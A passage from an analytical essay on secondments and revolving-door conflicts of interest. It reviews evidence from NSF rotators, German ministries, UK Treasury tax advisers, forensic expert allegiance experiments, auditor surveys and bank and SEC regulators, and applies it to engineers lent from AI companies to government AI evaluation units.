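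The matching cannot rule out that the rotators' departments were already following a different trend, because no one in either group had won NSF money beforehand and so there are no earlier grants to compare. A department that sends a professor to the NSF may already have decided to pursue NSF money. However, Kolympiris and colleagues compared earlier trends among all the staff, including those with grants, and found no sign of a difference. They could also trace enough career histories for only 37 of the 203 rotators who met their criteria, though these 37 looked much like the rest.

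### Learning or favouritism

Grants to a rotator's colleagues could rise because the colleagues learned to write better proposals, or because NSF staff favoured people connected to a former insider. Kolympiris et al. argue that the colleagues learned. In their interviews, rotators described steering colleagues towards suitable programmes, reading drafts and explaining what reviewers look for. Six of the ten interviewed colleagues without earlier NSF grants named the rotator as a valuable source of help. The increase came mostly in the second and third years after the rotator's return, about when proposals written with the rotator's help would have been funded. However, colleagues who had benefited from favouritism might not know it, and would have little reason to mention it if they did.

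The researchers therefore tested for favouritism. If the NSF were rewarding the department, colleagues who already held grants should have gained as well. The estimated gain for this group was about $800,000, but it was not statistically significant, and the margin of error was wide enough to include both no effect and a very large one. The researchers attribute the inflated estimate to nine scientists with exceptionally large earlier grants. Because the estimate is so imprecise, the test could hardly have ruled out favouritism.

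A better test used rotators who moved to a different university after their time at the NSF. Average funding among their new colleagues rose from $54,577 to $101,747, while among their former colleagues it stayed at about $108,000. If rotators had been using their connections to help old friends, funding would have risen among their former colleagues instead. They might still have used those connections to help their new employers, and the researchers treat the result with caution because so few rotators moved.

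They also checked whether the NSF had been funding weaker work. Grants awarded in 2009 to rotators' colleagues led to an average of 6.0 publications, with 95 citations, compared with 6.8 publications and 97 citations for grants to scientists in other departments. Neither difference was statistically significant. This is evidence against blatant favouritism, but the grants to colleagues could still include a few weak proposals that were funded because a reviewer recognised the department.

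Kolympiris et al. report that rotators did not increase the number of grants their colleagues won, so any increase in funding must have come from larger grants. Yet they also report that grants in their sample were no larger than NSF grants in general. That comparison seems to have pooled scientists with and without a rotator colleague, so it can't resolve the apparent contradiction. The NSF's records of rejected proposals might, but the agency does not release them for individual applicants.

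Learning seems the likelier explanation, and the rotators' old colleagues are the best evidence for it. But the gain can still harm others. If those colleagues produced about as much from their grants as other recipients did, then inside knowledge mostly moved money between equally good applicants, at the expense of universities that had lent nobody. An AI company would have a similar advantage over its rivals if its engineer came back from an evaluation unit knowing which tests the unit ran and how it interpreted borderline results, even if she had treated every company fairly while she was there.

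### Company staff in German ministries

The rotators' universities gained after the loan, but in Germany the main worry was what lending organisations might gain during it. Press reports and parliamentary questions in late 2006 and early 2007 revealed that companies and trade associations had employees working inside federal ministries, often while still paying them. The Federal Court of Audit (Bundesrechnungshof) examined the practice for the years 2004 to 2006 and reported in spring 2008.

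LobbyControl and Campact's *Kritische Bewertung des Bundesrechnungshof-Berichtes zu externen Mitarbeitern in den Ministerien* (2008) summarises a federal audit of outside staff on loan to German ministries. Both are campaign groups that wanted to end such loans. The ministries had between 88 and 106 outside staff in each of the three years covered. More than two-thirds stayed for over six months, and one stayed for five years. The sending organisation bore the cost in over 60% of cases. Just under a quarter of the staff came from private companies, interest groups and associations. Most of the others came from bodies that the federal government owned, funded or was otherwise close to. These bodies have their own interests but are not what people usually mean by lobbyists.

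More than 60% of the outside staff wrote briefings for the ministry's leadership, and more than 60% helped represent the government to outsiders. More than a quarter took part in awarding public contracts. Over 20% worked on draft laws or regulations, some of which affected their own employer's business. The percentages cover all outside staff, so they do not show how often people from private companies did each kind of work.

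The auditors described 20 especially problematic cases. In one, an outside employee helped a ministry assess an EU directive. The ministry then argued in Brussels that the directive was unnecessary, partly because it would threaten the business model of the company that had sent her. This case is about the closest the audit comes to evidence of influence over policy. But ministries often defend companies without having borrowed staff from them, and the summary does not include what officials thought before she arrived.

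In another case, a listed technology company had an employee in the Foreign Office, where she helped to prepare visits abroad. The ministry did not tell its foreign contacts that she was an outsider, because it wanted to present a united front. The company won additional orders as a result of the ministry's work. The head of the unit saw nothing wrong with that, since promoting business was part of the unit's job. The company's gain is documented, but it is less clear how much of it depended on having an employee in the ministry, which might have promoted the company anyway.

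The auditors found no concrete grounds to suspect deliberate abuse, and no appreciable harm to the government or the public interest. LobbyControl and Campact objected that the auditors had only sampled the work and had not questioned possible witnesses systematically, so they were unlikely to uncover abuse. They also thought the auditors had overlooked what secondees took back to their employers, such as contacts and knowledge of internal procedures. Both objections are reasonable. The audit found opportunities for abuse in a large share of cases but no abuse, which is weak evidence that abuse was common and only slightly better evidence that it was rare. The auditors said they could not judge with certainty how likely the risks were to materialise.

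They saw no need to question staff exchanges in principle, according to a contribution published by Netzwerk Recherche (2008), a German association of investigative journalists. They recommended that loans normally last no more than six months, and that outside staff should not lead the drafting of laws, help award contracts or work on matters that touched their employer's specific business interests. The government largely adopted these recommendations in an administrative rule of 17 July 2008. It also had to report on the loans to two parliamentary committees every six months.

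Some of the staff loans the government reported under the new system still looked odd. *Wie ein Schüleraustausch* (Stötzel, 2008) gives the example of an employee of the Federation of German Industries who spent three months working on competition law at the economics ministry, at the federation's expense. The stated purpose was to gain professional experience by seeing how government works. He may well have gained it, and the federation may well have valued having someone who had seen how the ministry approached competition law.

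The Bundesrechnungshof, Germany's federal audit office, checked how the rule on outside staff was working in 2011 and reported to parliament with updated figures two years later. *Einsatz externer Personen in der Bundesverwaltung* (2013) counted 177 outside staff between 2008 and 2012. It credited the rule with making the loans more transparent and easier to control, but most loans still lasted well over six months and some more than two years. The rule had set easier conditions for exchanges, which the government had imagined as two-way, but ministries also applied those conditions to one-way loans. This disabled some of the main protections against outside influence. The Foreign Office generally let lending organisations keep paying salaries after the normal period had ended. The auditors also suspected that some ministries were using the loans to cover staff shortages.

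The NSF results suggest that the six-month limit could have reduced what companies gained from lending staff, if the ministries had kept to it, because rotators' colleagues gained little from loans of less than 16 months. A German company has different needs from a university and might learn what it wanted in a few weeks, but a secondee still has less to bring back from a short loan.

### Accountants at the UK Treasury

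The best-known dispute in Britain is about how secondees use their knowledge after they return. In April 2013 the Public Accounts Committee, a committee of MPs that examines public spending, reported on large accountancy firms and tax avoidance. Its chair, Margaret Hodge, said in UK Parliament's *HMRC weak in efforts dealing with tax avoidance* (2013) that the four largest firms earned £2 billion a year from tax work in the UK. These firms also lent staff to the Treasury to advise on tax legislation, and Hodge argued that the staff returned knowing enough about the new laws to find loopholes for their clients. Public Finance's *PAC slams 'conflict of interest' of Big Four tax staff in Whitehall* (2013) reported the committee's view that firms which advise on tax avoidance should not be allowed to work for the government.

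The committee's main example was KPMG and the patent box, a scheme that lets companies pay less tax on profits from patented inventions. At a hearing in January 2013, Hodge said that a KPMG employee had been the "lead policy adviser" on secondment to the Treasury, where his work included developing the patent box (Tax Journal, *Treasury and HMRC ask tax professionals to provide technical support*). KPMG later produced marketing brochures about the scheme. According to the New Statesman (2013), the committee concluded that the firms "appear to use their insider knowledge of legislation to sell clients advice".

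KPMG's head of tax, Jane McCormick, replied in Tax Journal's *PAC's analysis 'bears almost no resemblance to reality'* that the firm provided secondees at the government's request. She said they gave technical and commercial advice so that officials could make informed choices, but did not write legislation or make policy decisions. The Treasury and the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), also rejected Hodge's accusation that they were too close to the firms. Two years later, the Treasury said in response to a freedom-of-information request, reported in Taxation (2015), that it benefited from secondments in both directions, as it had under successive governments.

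McCormick and Hodge could both be right, because McCormick denied that secondees controlled the drafting, whereas Hodge mainly criticised what they did with their knowledge afterwards. An adviser who never writes a clause may still know why officials chose one definition over another, which would be useful to a client who wants to stay just inside it.

The brochures show that KPMG sold advice on the patent box, but not that the secondee made that advice better. The government created the relief so that companies would use it, and any competent tax firm would have advertised its help with claims. Stronger evidence would be that KPMG produced its advice before its rivals could, or that its clients claimed the relief in ways that officials had discussed privately but not published. Without such evidence, the case establishes only that KPMG had an opportunity and a commercial motive.

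### Why governments borrow staff anyway

Governments often need knowledge that their own officials do not have. Taxation's *The Public Accounts Committee is wrong about the loaning of tax advisers* (2013) defended the loans to HMRC as mutually beneficial and argued that HMRC needed wide commercial knowledge. Even the German auditors found a clear need for outsiders' specialist knowledge in some of the cases they examined. The need is probably greater in AI, because a few companies hold much of the experience of training and testing the most capable models.

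Public pay limits make loans even more attractive. Suppose an engineer earns £250,000 a year at an AI company and a government department can pay at most £100,000, so it can hire her only if she takes a large pay cut. If the company lends her and charges the department £100,000 a year, the department can afford her and the company covers the other £150,000. The company might do this out of public spirit or to develop its staff, but its managers would naturally also ask what it was getting for the money. The likely answers are knowledge, contacts, influence and business. In such a loan, the department makes up part of the market rate with these benefits instead of money.

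The NSF used to bear the cost of its rotators, but it began to require universities to pay a share, partly because policymakers argued that the universities benefited. Rotators do have less time for their own research, but a gain of $138,367 for each previously unfunded colleague makes the argument for sharing the cost quite persuasive.

The German auditors raised two problems that are harder to solve with money. A ministry that keeps borrowing specialists may never train its own, and will eventually be unable to judge the specialists' work or supervise them properly. The auditors also observed that the skills a ministry wants are usually found only in fields where the sender has important interests of its own. For example, an AI evaluation unit that needs someone who knows how companies test their models will most easily find that person at a company whose models the unit evaluates.

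Loans also favour organisations that can spare people. LobbyControl and Campact found that the private bodies that had placed staff in German ministries were almost exclusively large companies, business associations and foundations close to business. Trade unionists and people from medium-sized companies were rare, and there was nobody from environmental, consumer or social groups. This imbalance is a problem even if every secondee behaves perfectly, because secondees still know their own industry's difficulties better than anyone else's. The two groups suggested public hearings instead. Hearings would give more people a say, but they cannot provide a ministry with someone to run a technical project for a year.

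### Secondments into UK AI policy

The same questions have now come up in AI policy. According to openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* (2026), three organisations placed staff in the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which develops the government's AI policy and houses AISI. The Tony Blair Institute (TBI), the former prime minister's think tank and consultancy, and the Ellison Institute of Technology, a research organisation in Oxford, sent senior people. Faculty, a British AI company with links to TBI, also sent a member of staff.

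In the most unusual case, TBI hired a senior civil servant responsible for leading the government's AI programme, then seconded her straight back to the same job. openDemocracy describes this as a potential loophole in the rules meant to stop former civil servants from lobbying their old colleagues. Those rules deal with people who approach government from outside after leaving it. An official who changes employer but keeps the same job has no need to lobby her colleagues, because she can raise her views with them in meetings.

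Secondments are usually justified by the new skills they bring in, but DSIT already had this official's skills. It could perhaps argue that she would have left anyway and that the secondment kept her expertise in the department for longer. That would be a reasonable defence if true, but it would also mean that TBI, a policy organisation, now employed the person running a government programme in which it took a close interest. TBI gained a member of staff who knew the programme thoroughly and could keep following it from the inside.

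The reported facts about who employed the official and where she worked are evidence that TBI had an opportunity to influence government policy, but they don't establish that it changed policy. Evidence of influence would have to come from her work. Because she held the same post under two employers, someone with access to the files could compare her advice before and after the move, especially on questions where TBI had taken a public position. A sudden shift towards TBI's view would be suspicious, though new ministers or new events could also have caused it. If her advice stayed the same, TBI might have had no effect on her, or it might have hired her because she already agreed with it.

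Faculty's position is different because it sells AI services, so the gain to look for is later business. UK departments publish many of the contracts they award, so this is easier to check than a change in anyone's opinions. A rise in Faculty's government work after the placement would not by itself show that the placement helped, since public spending on AI has been growing and other suppliers may have done just as well. A better test would compare Faculty with firms of similar size and experience that bid for the same kind of work but had nobody inside the department.

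## Does working for one side change an expert's judgement?

An organisation can benefit from lending an expert even if her work for the host is impeccable. It is harder to tell from real secondments whether the work itself changes, because senders and hosts choose who takes part. An experimenter can avoid this problem by giving many experts the same material, telling half that they work for one side and half that they work for the other, and comparing their conclusions. Forensic psychologists have run such experiments on practising members of their own profession.

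### The same files for both sides

In 2013, twenty American states had laws that let them confine sex offenders after their sentences ended if experts thought them likely to offend again. The experts are psychologists and psychiatrists, and the prosecution or the defence usually hires them. Daniel Murrie and Marcus Boccaccini had already found that experts' scores in real Texas cases tended to favour the side that hired them. But lawyers look for experts they expect to agree with them, so the experts might have differed before anyone hired them. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* likewise argues that field studies in general can show that experts are partial but not why.

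Murrie, Boccaccini, Guarnera and Rufino (2013) staged a fake consultation for *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, they offered experts free training in two common risk-assessment tools if they came back later to score case files for $100 each. Of the 118 who signed up, 108 returned three weeks later. Each spent about 15 minutes with a lawyer, who claimed to work for the prosecution when meeting half of them and for the defence when meeting the other half. They all scored the same three files from real cases, and some scored a fourth.

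The lawyer slanted his talk only mildly. In the defence version, he might say that not every sex offender poses a high risk of reoffending, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*. Only four participants guessed that the consultation was a sham.

The researchers assigned the sides at random, so naturally severe experts were equally likely to end up on either side. With about 50 people in each group, such differences should largely cancel out, including those nobody thought to measure. The ten people who dropped out are not much of a concern either, since they left before meeting the lawyer. A consistent gap between the groups must therefore come from something that happened after the assignment.

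The researchers found that experts who thought they were working for the prosecution scored the same offenders about three points higher, on average, than those who thought they were working for the defence. The scores were on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), a 40-point scale. The largest difference between the group averages was 0.85 of a standard deviation (d = 0.85). At that effect size, if scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

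The gap was smaller on the Static-99R, which relies mostly on facts from the offender's record, such as age and previous convictions. RSOL Wisconsin's *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools* (2013) reports that the gap was statistically significant in only one of the four cases. Scoring the PCL-R requires more interpretation, such as judging whether someone is "glib" or "superficially charming".

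In the most quoted result, the prosecution expert's PCL-R score was more than six points above the defence expert's in 29% of the possible pairs of opposing experts. Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that normal variation should produce such a gap in fewer than 3% of pairs.

That comparison probably overstates the effect. If the three-point difference corresponds to the largest effect size, scores within each group had a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. With that spread, about 11% of pairs would show a six-point gap in the same direction even if nobody favoured a side. Adding the three-point difference raises the figure to about 27%, close to what the researchers observed. On this rough estimate, taking a side somewhat more than doubled the number of large disagreements. The rest came from disagreement between experts that was unrelated to side and greater than the instrument's reputation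 would lead one to expect.

The experiment also had no neutral group, so the scores cannot show whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defence's too low, or both. The researchers claim an allegiance effect only "among some forensic experts", since an average difference of three points could come from small shifts by everyone or large shifts by a few.

The lawyer hinted to experts on both sides that more paid work might follow if the consultation went well. The hint therefore does not undermine the comparison between the sides, but it makes it harder to separate the effect of the current assignment from that of career prospects. Some experts may have been trying to please a future client, and the design cannot show how large the gap would have been without that incentive.

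The experts' opinions of themselves did not help predict who would be biased. When Murrie and Boccaccini later sent participants their scores and asked who was most vulnerable to bias, public-sector experts named private practitioners, older experts named younger ones, and newcomers named experienced ones. The differences in scores were unrelated to experience, speciality or attitudes towards sex offenders. An evaluation unit that asked its secondees whether their employer influenced them would probably get similarly unreliable answers.

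### When accuracy pays

An expert who gives a score that suits their side may know it is wrong. Researchers can test whether partisans believe their own public assessments by also asking for a private judgement and rewarding them for getting it right.

Suppose a consultant tells the public that her client's company is worth £12 million but thinks it is worth £10 million. If someone then pays her according to the accuracy of a private estimate, she should write down £10 million. If she writes £11.8 million and loses money by it, she has probably persuaded herself that the company is worth more than she first thought.

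Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, compared people's public and private judgements. They found that affiliation with an interested party easily influenced people's judgements, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Public and private judgements were consistent, so the researchers inferred that participants believed their biased assessments.

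The finding suggests that deliberate dishonesty is a poor general explanation of partisan judgement. It also suggests that paying evaluators for accuracy, or threatening to penalise them for lying, would have limited effects, because people who believe they are already accurate see nothing to correct. But a fee for accuracy is a weaker incentive than a career, and people who take on a role for an experiment have no professional reputation to lose if they are wrong.

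In an article on accounting scandals, *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argued that professionals are often unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them. They called this process "moral seduction". A common explanation is that self-interest works quickly and automatically, whereas professional duty takes deliberate thought. By the time an auditor asks whether she is being fair, she may already have a preferred answer and be favouring evidence that supports it.

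### Auditors, supervisors and inspectors

People in the experiments had known their side for only minutes or hours. Secondees work with theirs for months, during which their attachments may grow or fade in ways a short experiment cannot show. Surveys of people in oversight jobs come closer to that situation, though they lack random assignment.

In *Auditors' Identification with Their Clients and Its Effect on Auditors' Objectivity*, Bamber and Iyer (2007) asked practising auditors how strongly they identified with a client. Svanberg and Öhman (2015) followed this up in *Auditors' identification with their clients*, which covered auditors in Sweden outside the four largest firms. Veltrop and de Haan asked Dutch financial supervisors about the whole sector rather than one client. The oldest of these surveys, Makkai and Braithwaite's *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (1992), covered government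 inspectors of Australian nursing homes.

| Survey | Attachment measured | Conduct or attitude measured | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bamber and Iyer, 252 auditors | Identification with a client | Readiness to accept the client's preferred position | Stronger identification, more acceptance |
| Svanberg and Öhman, 141 auditors | Identification with a client | The same, and other acts that lower the quality of an audit | Stronger identification, more of both |
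| Veltrop and de Haan, 254 supervisors | Six statements about the financial sector | Supervisor's guess at how the boss would rate her work | Correlation of −0.05; −0.17 after adjustment |
| Makkai and Braithwaite, nursing-home inspectors | Identification with the industry; sympathy with homes' difficulties | Toughness in attitudes to enforcement | Three separate dimensions, with different predictors |

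The auditor surveys best fit the simple idea that working closely with one side shifts an expert's judgement towards it. Auditors who felt closer to a client were more willing to give in to it. But the same auditors reported both their closeness and their willingness to give in, and giving in to a client may itself make an auditor feel closer to it. Bamber and Iyer also point out that auditors need to know a client well to plan a good audit, so a firm cannot remove the risk by assigning auditors who don't know the client.

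Neidermeyer and colleagues (2017) surveyed 198 auditors in Sweden and found that those whose clients showed "transformational" leadership, an inspiring and persuasive style of management, were less objective. Identification with the client accounted for only part of this, so an auditor may give way to an impressive finance director without thinking of the company as "we".

The Dutch result is weaker than the paper's conclusions suggest. Supervisors who identified more with the financial sector rated their own performance only slightly lower, and the raw correlation of −0.05 could easily be chance. The link appeared once Veltrop and de Haan compared supervisors with similar attachments to their agency and profession. This adjustment is reasonable, because people who identify strongly with one group tend to identify with others too, and supervisors more attached to their profession reported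 better performance. The effect was still small. A supervisor who scored one point higher on the seven-point identification scale rated her performance about 0.12 points lower, also on a seven-point scale.

The adjusted link also varied around that average, depending on supervisors' professional identity. It was about −0.37 for those whose professional identity was one standard deviation below the mean, and about −0.03, or practically nothing, for those one standard deviation above. Similarly, Bamber and Iyer found that auditors with a stronger professional identity gave way less often. A strong professional identity may therefore protect the judgement of people who also feel close to those they check. Drawing on social identity theory, Bauer adds a condition in *The Effects of Situated Client Identity and Professional Identity Salience*, which is that the professional identity has to be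 prominent in the auditor's mind when she makes the judgement.

In the Dutch survey, supervisors who had served longer at the agency identified slightly more with the financial sector (a standardised coefficient of 0.14, statistically significant), although Veltrop and de Haan, whose regression produced this result, wrote that time at the agency had no effect. Either socialisation or attrition could have caused the difference. It is too small to support much of an argument, but it is in the direction that people worried about long placements would expect.

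A later study by Veltrop and colleagues addressed the main weakness of the first, its reliance on self-rated performance, by examining leniency itself. It combined an experiment with a survey at two Dutch supervisory agencies. Supervisors who identified with the financial sector were more lenient, and a strong professional identity again weakened the link between previous work in the sector and leniency.

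Makkai and Braithwaite found that capture among nursing-home inspectors had three distinct parts, which were identification with the industry, sympathy with the problems homes had in meeting standards, and lack of toughness. An inspector could therefore feel for an understaffed home and still insist that it meet the standard. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry were less tough. Identification and sympathy depended on whether inspectors hoped for a job in the industry rather than whether they had come from one.

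This complicates the usual account, in which people come to identify with an industry by working in it and are then lenient towards it. The former managers may have been less tough because they knew which breaches mattered, or because they had once been inspected themselves. And if people begin to identify with an industry when they hope to join it, what looks like drift may partly be preparation for a career move. The survey also measured toughness as an attitude, so it does not show which homes passed their inspections.

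In the surveys, more experienced auditors said they were less likely to give way, but in the forensic experiment, experience made no difference. Auditors may learn to resist pressure through their work in a way that forensic experts don't, or those who gave way too often may have left the profession. Another possibility is that experienced professionals know better what they ought to say on a questionnaire.

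### Four ways to lower one rating

The experiments show that taking a side can change a judgement, and the surveys suggest that attachment often goes with leniency. To see how this might happen, suppose the engineer lent to an evaluation unit has to rate the severity of a test result from her own company's model. With one hint from a tester, the model completed four of the six stages of an attack on a simulated office network. On the severity scale of 1 to 5, a 4 triggers a formal warning. The unit's manual does not specify how much a hint should count, so a careful evaluator could defend either a 3 or a 4.

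Shared identity might lead her to a 3 because she knows the people who built the model's safeguards and thinks of them as competent and well-meaning, so the failure looks to her like a near miss. The surveys measure this kind of attachment but cannot show that it came first. The Swiss army study that Kwak cites comes closer to isolating it because it used randomly assigned platoons, but it measured trust rather than professional judgement.

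One-sided information could lead her to the same rating even if she felt no loyalty and weighed what she heard fairly. Her old colleagues explain that the simulated network was easier to attack than a real one, but nobody tells her that a real attacker could have supplied the hint himself. In the forensic experiment, everyone read the same files, so differences in the case evidence cannot explain the gap. The lawyer's slanted talk might explain it, and the design does not separate the effect of that talk from the effect of being assigned to a side.

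Reciprocity is the wish to return a favour. The company has held her job open and may still be paying her, so issuing a formal warning could feel ungrateful. None of these studies isolates the effect of reciprocity. The forensic experts received the same fee on both sides, so the size of the payment did not cause the gap, but each may still have felt some obligation to the side that was paying.

Motivated reasoning means holding unwelcome evidence to a higher standard than welcome evidence. Suppose an evaluator would prefer to give her employer's model a score of 3. She examines a hint in the transcript closely, decides that it was decisive, and discounts the last two stages the model completed. If a rival's model had produced the same transcript, she might have mentioned the hint only in a footnote. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman provide the best evidence for this mechanism, because their participants'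 private judgements shifted even when they had a reason to be accurate. But shared identity or one-sided information can also lead people to sincere but mistaken beliefs, so the result is stronger evidence that participants weren't deliberately slanting their judgements than that motivated reasoning was the cause.

The mechanisms can also reinforce one another. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* describes how being hired can make an expert feel part of a team, while unconscious processes lead the expert to emphasise evidence that suits the team and disregard the rest. If that is right, it may be impossible to attribute each part of a biased rating to a single mechanism.

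All four could also push the engineer in the other direction. Her current assignment is with the unit, and the forensic experts leaned towards their new client after 15 minutes with its lawyer. If her colleagues at the unit see their job as finding dangers that companies have missed, she may settle on a 4 to show she is one of them. Officials on loan to the European Commission also reported loyalties that matched their current post. Her ties to her company are older and include a salary, but nobody has measured which of the two influences is stronger.

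Either pull could matter a lot near a threshold. If qualified evaluators' ratings of the same transcript had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, an effect as large as the biggest in the forensic experiment would create a gap of about 0.7 points between the ratings of evaluators who leaned towards the company and those who leaned towards the unit. That would often be enough to decide whether the company received a warning. It would matter much less for a result that almost everyone rated 1 or 5.

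### Which AI tests leave room for judgement?

Palo Alto University's *What should forensic psychologists know about PCL-R training* links the larger gap on the PCL-R to the amount of clinical inference the instrument requires. If the same applies to AI evaluation, evaluators' loyalties should matter most where they have to interpret what a model did, and least where software checks answers against a key. Much of an evaluation unit's work falls between the two.

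| Evaluation task | What decides the score | Where an expert's leaning could still enter |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Software compares answers with a key | Choice of questions and pass mark |
| Programming problems | Software runs fixed checks on the code | Time allowed, tools provided, runs discarded as faulty |
| Simulated break-in with a hidden password | Software checks whether the model found it | Number of attempts, hints, credit for partial progress |
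| Long answers that another AI model grades | The grading model applies written criteria | Wording of the criteria, choice of grader, disputed grades |
| Severity of a dangerous answer | An expert's rating | The rating itself |
| Whether a company's safeguards are adequate | Experts' overall assessment | The meaning of "adequate" and the weight of each weakness |

The last two tasks resemble scoring the PCL-R. An expert reads a long record, applies criteria that leave gaps, and produces a number or a finding that looks more precise than the reasoning behind it. The first two are even more structured than scoring the Static-99R, at least once someone has set the rules.

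Experts can favour a side when they interpret a score, even if the scoring is automatic. To interpret a Static-99R score, an expert has to compare it with a reference group, and the choice of group changes how dangerous the same offender appears. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* summarises a 2014 survey of 109 experts, whose reporting and interpretation of scores varied with the side they usually worked for. Lawyers may have picked experts who already preferred one approach, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment. An evaluator can similarly change how an AI model's score looks by choosing whether to compare it with the previous model's, a rival's or a human expert's.

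Experts also make choices before the scoring starts. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing a simulated break-in on any one attempt, and the unit will report the capability if the model succeeds at least once. The chance of a report is 10% with one attempt and about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰) with ten independent attempts. An engineer who sincerely thinks a single attempt is more realistic could keep the capability out of most reports without changing any scores. So for automatically scored tests, it matters more who sets the number of attempts, the tools and the rules for discarding runs than who reads the results.

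The effect in AI evaluation could be smaller than in the forensic experiment, where experts worked alone for one party to a dispute. An evaluation unit can have several people check a rating and has no client in the same sense. But the effect could also be larger, because the forensic experts' only ties to that party were a short talk, a modest fee and a hint of more work. These are much weaker ties than several years at a company and a job to return to there.

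Researchers could test this by adapting the forensic study's design. They would give qualified evaluators identical transcripts and randomly assign them to three groups. One group would be told that the developer had commissioned the ratings, and another that a government unit had. The third would be told of no client, which would provide the neutral comparison that the forensic study lacked. Researchers would need about 22 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.85 standard deviations. Detecting an effect half that size would require about 87 per group, which may be more qualified evaluators than any single unit could recruit.

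## How do career prospects and self-selection shape what experts say?

The forensic experts had little to gain by favouring the side that hired them. An evaluator who hopes to join an AI company could gain a great deal, but it isn't obvious how that would affect her findings. She might go easy on the company to win its goodwill, or be especially strict to show her skill at finding faults, which companies need.

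Public debate mostly assumes that officials go easy on firms they might later work for. *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2019) quotes the former US congressman Barney Frank, who said that criticising a firm and then hoping for a job there "goes against what we know about human nature". Since the 1990s, economists have made the opposite case, that if firms hire officials for their expertise, officials have a reason to master their subject and enforce the rules strictly enough for future employers to notice.

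### What a future job is worth

The strength of either incentive depends on how much more the new job pays, how long the expert expects to hold it, and how far her behaviour now changes her chance of getting it:

Value of a behaviour = extra pay per year × expected years in the job × change in the chance of getting it

Ambition alone could make an evaluator strict. Suppose, using invented figures, that she could earn £400,000 a year more at an AI company and would expect to stay for three years, so the job is worth £1.2 million to her. If a lenient report raised her chance of getting it by one percentage point, leniency would be worth £12,000. If a reputation for finding flaws raised her chance by three points, strictness would be worth £36,000.

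Leniency can become worth more to her than her reputation if fewer companies are hiring. Suppose the three points come from five companies, each 0.6 points more likely to hire her because of her reputation. The lenient report helps only with the company whose model she tested. If only that company had a vacancy, her reputation would be worth £7,200 and leniency would still be worth £12,000.

Kempf uses a similar idea in a formal model of analysts at a credit rating agency. An analyst works harder until the burden of a little more effort equals its expected benefit, which is the increase in her chance of a better job multiplied by what that job would add to her lifetime earnings. Effort changes that chance most when the chance is near one half, so an analyst who is almost certain of an offer, or has almost no hope of one, has little reason to work harder.

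These sums leave out tax, the risk of exposure and the discomfort of doing a job badly. People can also be influenced without working them out, since someone who would like a job at a company may find its explanations more convincing. A secondee already has a job to return to, so her extra pay would come from a promotion, which only her home employer can grant.

### Bank regulators and securities lawyers

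If banks rewarded lenient regulators with jobs, fewer regulators should leave for the private sector when enforcement is tough. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi tested this in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), using the online CVs of about 34,000 current and former American bank regulators. They counted severe enforcement actions, such as cease-and-desist orders and the withdrawal of deposit insurance, by agency, state and year.

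More regulators left when enforcement was tough, but the increase in people entering regulation was about six times as large. Lucca and colleagues think that people may join an agency to learn complicated rules and then sell that knowledge to banks, which they call "regulatory schooling". This would create its own problem, because regulators would benefit from rules that were more complicated than necessary. Firms' hiring also fits this explanation. *Exposing the revolving door in executive branch agencies* reports that American firms appointed 10.3% to 28.9% more former regulators after the restrictiveness of the rules that applied to them rose by one standard deviation.

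However, these are totals for agencies and states. In a state where enforcement rose, the strictest examiners might have stayed while their more lenient colleagues took jobs at banks. Lucca and colleagues call their own evidence "admittedly naïve" and warn that it cannot rule out favours on a smaller scale.

*Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) used court records to trace 336 lawyers who had worked for the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. By the end of the data collection, 31% had left for private law firms. The researchers judged the lawyers' toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings ran alongside the civil case, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive.

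Lawyers who later joined private firms won larger damages on average in cases that involved damages, but they did not differ in the likelihood of criminal proceedings or of charges against the chief executive. The results were clearest for those who joined firms that specialised in defending clients against the SEC. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile for such work, rather than one with a typical amount, was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive.

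Better lawyers might both win more and receive more offers, so this doesn't prove that ambition made anyone work harder. deHaan and colleagues reply that talent alone should have produced tougher outcomes among all the lawyers who left for private practice, not just those who joined specialist firms. They controlled for education and experience, though these are crude measures of talent. They also found some signs of leniency in a few outcomes, where enforcement was weaker when the lawyers heading for specialist firms worked in Washington, or when the firm they joined already employed many former SEC staff.

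The study covers only cases the SEC has filed, so it would miss a lawyer who did a future employer a favour by not bringing one. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at a watchdog group, made this objection in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*. His group had found that current and former SEC staff were in contact long before investigations reached court.

An article in ProMarket describes another influence that the measures would miss. SEC lawyers deal constantly with defence lawyers but rarely meet those who bring private lawsuits on behalf of shareholders. They may therefore absorb the defence side's hostility to these lawsuits without anyone offering them a job. An SEC lawyer could win heavy damages in her own cases and still use her discretion in ways that make it harder for shareholders to sue.

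### Patent examiners

The best evidence of leniency comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) links just over a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. The law firms file applications for inventors, and the firms' names appear prominently on the correspondence examiners send.

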